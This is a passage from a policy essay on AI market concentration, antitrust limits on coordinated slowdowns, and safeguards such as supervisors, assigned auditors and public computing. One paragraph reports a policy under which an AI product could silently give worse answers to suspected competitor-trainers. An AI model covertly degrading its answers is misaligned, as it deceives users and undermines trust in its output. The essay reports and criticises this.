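However, the 5% may change with the number of developers. Vipra and Korinek argue that monopoly profits could pay for more powerful models sooner, and that dominant firms could corner the supply of chips and researchers. Two smaller developers might each be less dangerous than the one they replaced. Concentration also makes regulatory capture more likely, which weakens supervision. Vipra and Korinek therefore want governments to keep the market open to newcomers and hold the leading developers to high safety standards, much as they regulate public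 utilities.

Some ways of opening the industry to competition conflict less with safety than others. If a court made Google sell its cloud business, the number of frontier developers would stay the same, and rivals might be able to rent chips on fairer terms. Splitting Google DeepMind in two would add another frontier developer. Cheaper access to chips would still attract newcomers eventually, so separating cloud computing from AI development only postpones the choice between competition and safety. But it would let a government reduce the leaders' market power without immediately having more companies to supervise.

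### Cooperation that looks like a cartel

Antitrust law becomes an obstacle when safety depends on competitors acting together. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as deals between competitors to fix prices, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. People who prove that an illegal agreement cost them money can recover three times the loss. A developer may slow down by itself, even if it expects its rivals to follow, because it has made no agreement with them.

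| What developers do together | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks or dangerous uses | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Agree on a safety test | Usually lawful if other developers can use it too |
| Agree to delay more capable models | Risky, even if safety is the motive |
| Ask Congress for a law | Protected, even if the law would hurt competitors |

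Firms that jointly agree to a delay may violate antitrust law even if their motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

Developers faced this problem in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating on the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, using the companies' public statements as evidence. The suit claims that the four companies agreed to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit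 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman's remark is ambiguous, because he could have meant that OpenAI would slow down on its own, which is legal.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. At least in this case, officials were suspicious of the firms, even though they might have found it convenient to deal with a few cooperative ones.

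A slowdown by the leaders alone would do little to protect their position, because open-weight developers would catch up. But the companies could still profit by spending less on research. Suppose each of the four spends $10 billion a year on research, mainly to keep up with the other three. An agreement to halve this would save them a total of $20 billion a year, and their customers would wait longer for better models. If such an agreement were exempted from antitrust law, an outsider would therefore need to check that the companies were using the time for safety work.

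Narrower solutions carry less risk. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt only the sharing of information about threats. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether existing law is adequate or the agencies should issue clearer guidance. Vipra and Korinek favour guidance, but warn that developers who test one another's models could agree to be lenient. Ball suggests that companies share information through a neutral third party, as some already do through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

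Legislators could also order every leading developer to slow down, as California's SB 27 would. The companies would then be obeying a law, so they wouldn't need an agreement with one another. Targeted regulation has this advantage over self-regulation, and such an order wouldn't weaken antitrust law for any other purpose.

### When everyone depends on a few companies

In a concentrated market, a problem with one company's model can affect most users at once. Vipra and Korinek warn that applications could inherit a model's errors, an attacker could tamper with its training data, or its developer could withdraw it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to read scans, and any model has a 1% chance each year of a serious hidden failure. On average, ten hospitals a year will be affected, however many models they use. If they all use the same model, all 1,000 will be affected together about once a century.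 If they divide themselves equally among ten models, failures will come in groups of 100, and patients can go to a hospital that uses a different model.

Reliance on a single developer has already caused disruption on a small scale. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly changes, as Brookings notes. The shutdown of Fable 5 affected far more people. Regulation could make such failures more likely if it required every developer to use the same safety method and that method had a flaw. Regulation could also help, because a regulator that finds a fault in a widely used model needs only one company to repair it.

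A government can also use its power over a few companies for political ends. Officials can threaten five chief executives much more easily than thousands of businesses, and if they do it in private, a court has little to examine. One of the two courts that ruled on the Pentagon's action against Anthropic found the action retaliatory. Officials could use the same power to demand that a popular chatbot favour the government's views, or that a developer help with surveillance. A company with many government contracts might agree without a formal order.

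The companies can misuse their position too. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make.

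The opposite danger is that a company becomes too important to punish. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because doing so might harm the economy. AI developers could reach a similar position if hospitals, banks and armed forces came to rely on their models. Small fines would not restrain them. At its reported annualised revenue of $45 billion, Anthropic would take about 12 minutes to bring in enough to pay California's maximum penalty for one violation.

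So far, American officials have been willing to act against the leading developers. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market within hours, even though hundreds of millions of people could use it. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it shows how easily normal enforcement against a company in a dispute with the government can look like retaliation.

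### Safeguards

Published criteria would make favouritism and retaliation easier to detect. ARI wants a clear procedure for restricting a dangerous model, and penalties that don't depend on "political whims". It describes the restrictions on Anthropic and a request that OpenAI temporarily withhold GPT-5.6 as effectively a licensing scheme. If the criteria had been public, either company could have compared its treatment with the rules and with how its rivals were treated. Bank regulators already publish the method behind their list of systemically important banks, so a bank can predict whether it will be listed.

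Independent supervisors could use more judgement than a fixed list allows. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that the leading developers need officials who can demand information and decide what to investigate. Wills accepts that such supervisors sometimes have little accountability, and would use them only where no other kind of regulation would work. To prevent capture, governments can rotate supervisors between companies every few years, make them wait before joining a company they supervised, and have several agencies check the same firm. Banking shows that supervision is feasible, but officials may hesitate to use their powers, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank.

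Courts can protect a company from an unlawful order, but they are slow. Anthropic waited almost six months for its victory over the Pentagon's designation, whereas the export controls on its models lasted 18 days and ended before any court ruled. A judge can suspend an order much faster in an emergency, but may hesitate when the government says that national security is at stake. Courts also offer little help if a company would rather stay on good terms with the government than win in court. Customers and competitors would have to sue in its place, and they may lack the evidence or the legal right.

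Public computing would give researchers an alternative to the leading companies. Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing, which governments, philanthropists and companies would fund together. Its members could test developers' safety claims and train officials without needing a developer's permission. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, and says a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train. A commons would therefore do more to close the information gap than to limit market power. If a government chose who could use the commons, it would also gain another way to reward its friends.

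Ball proposes private governance, in which a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and accept yearly audits. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could withdraw a body's licence for ignoring violations. Because there would be several bodies, a company or politician would have to capture more than one to control the whole system, and a developer could leave a body that treated it unfairly.

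That freedom to leave also weakens private governance, because a body that wants customers has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest grades to many risky mortgage investments and were paid by the sellers. ARI considers private auditors useful only under a government that sets the standards and can act when the auditors fail. It would have the government do the checking at first, since an independent market for AI auditing doesn't yet exist.

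Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can solve much of this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their work. They reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. A regulator could assign auditors to five AI developers in the same way, but with so few clients it would be harder to keep the auditors from becoming dependent on any one developer.
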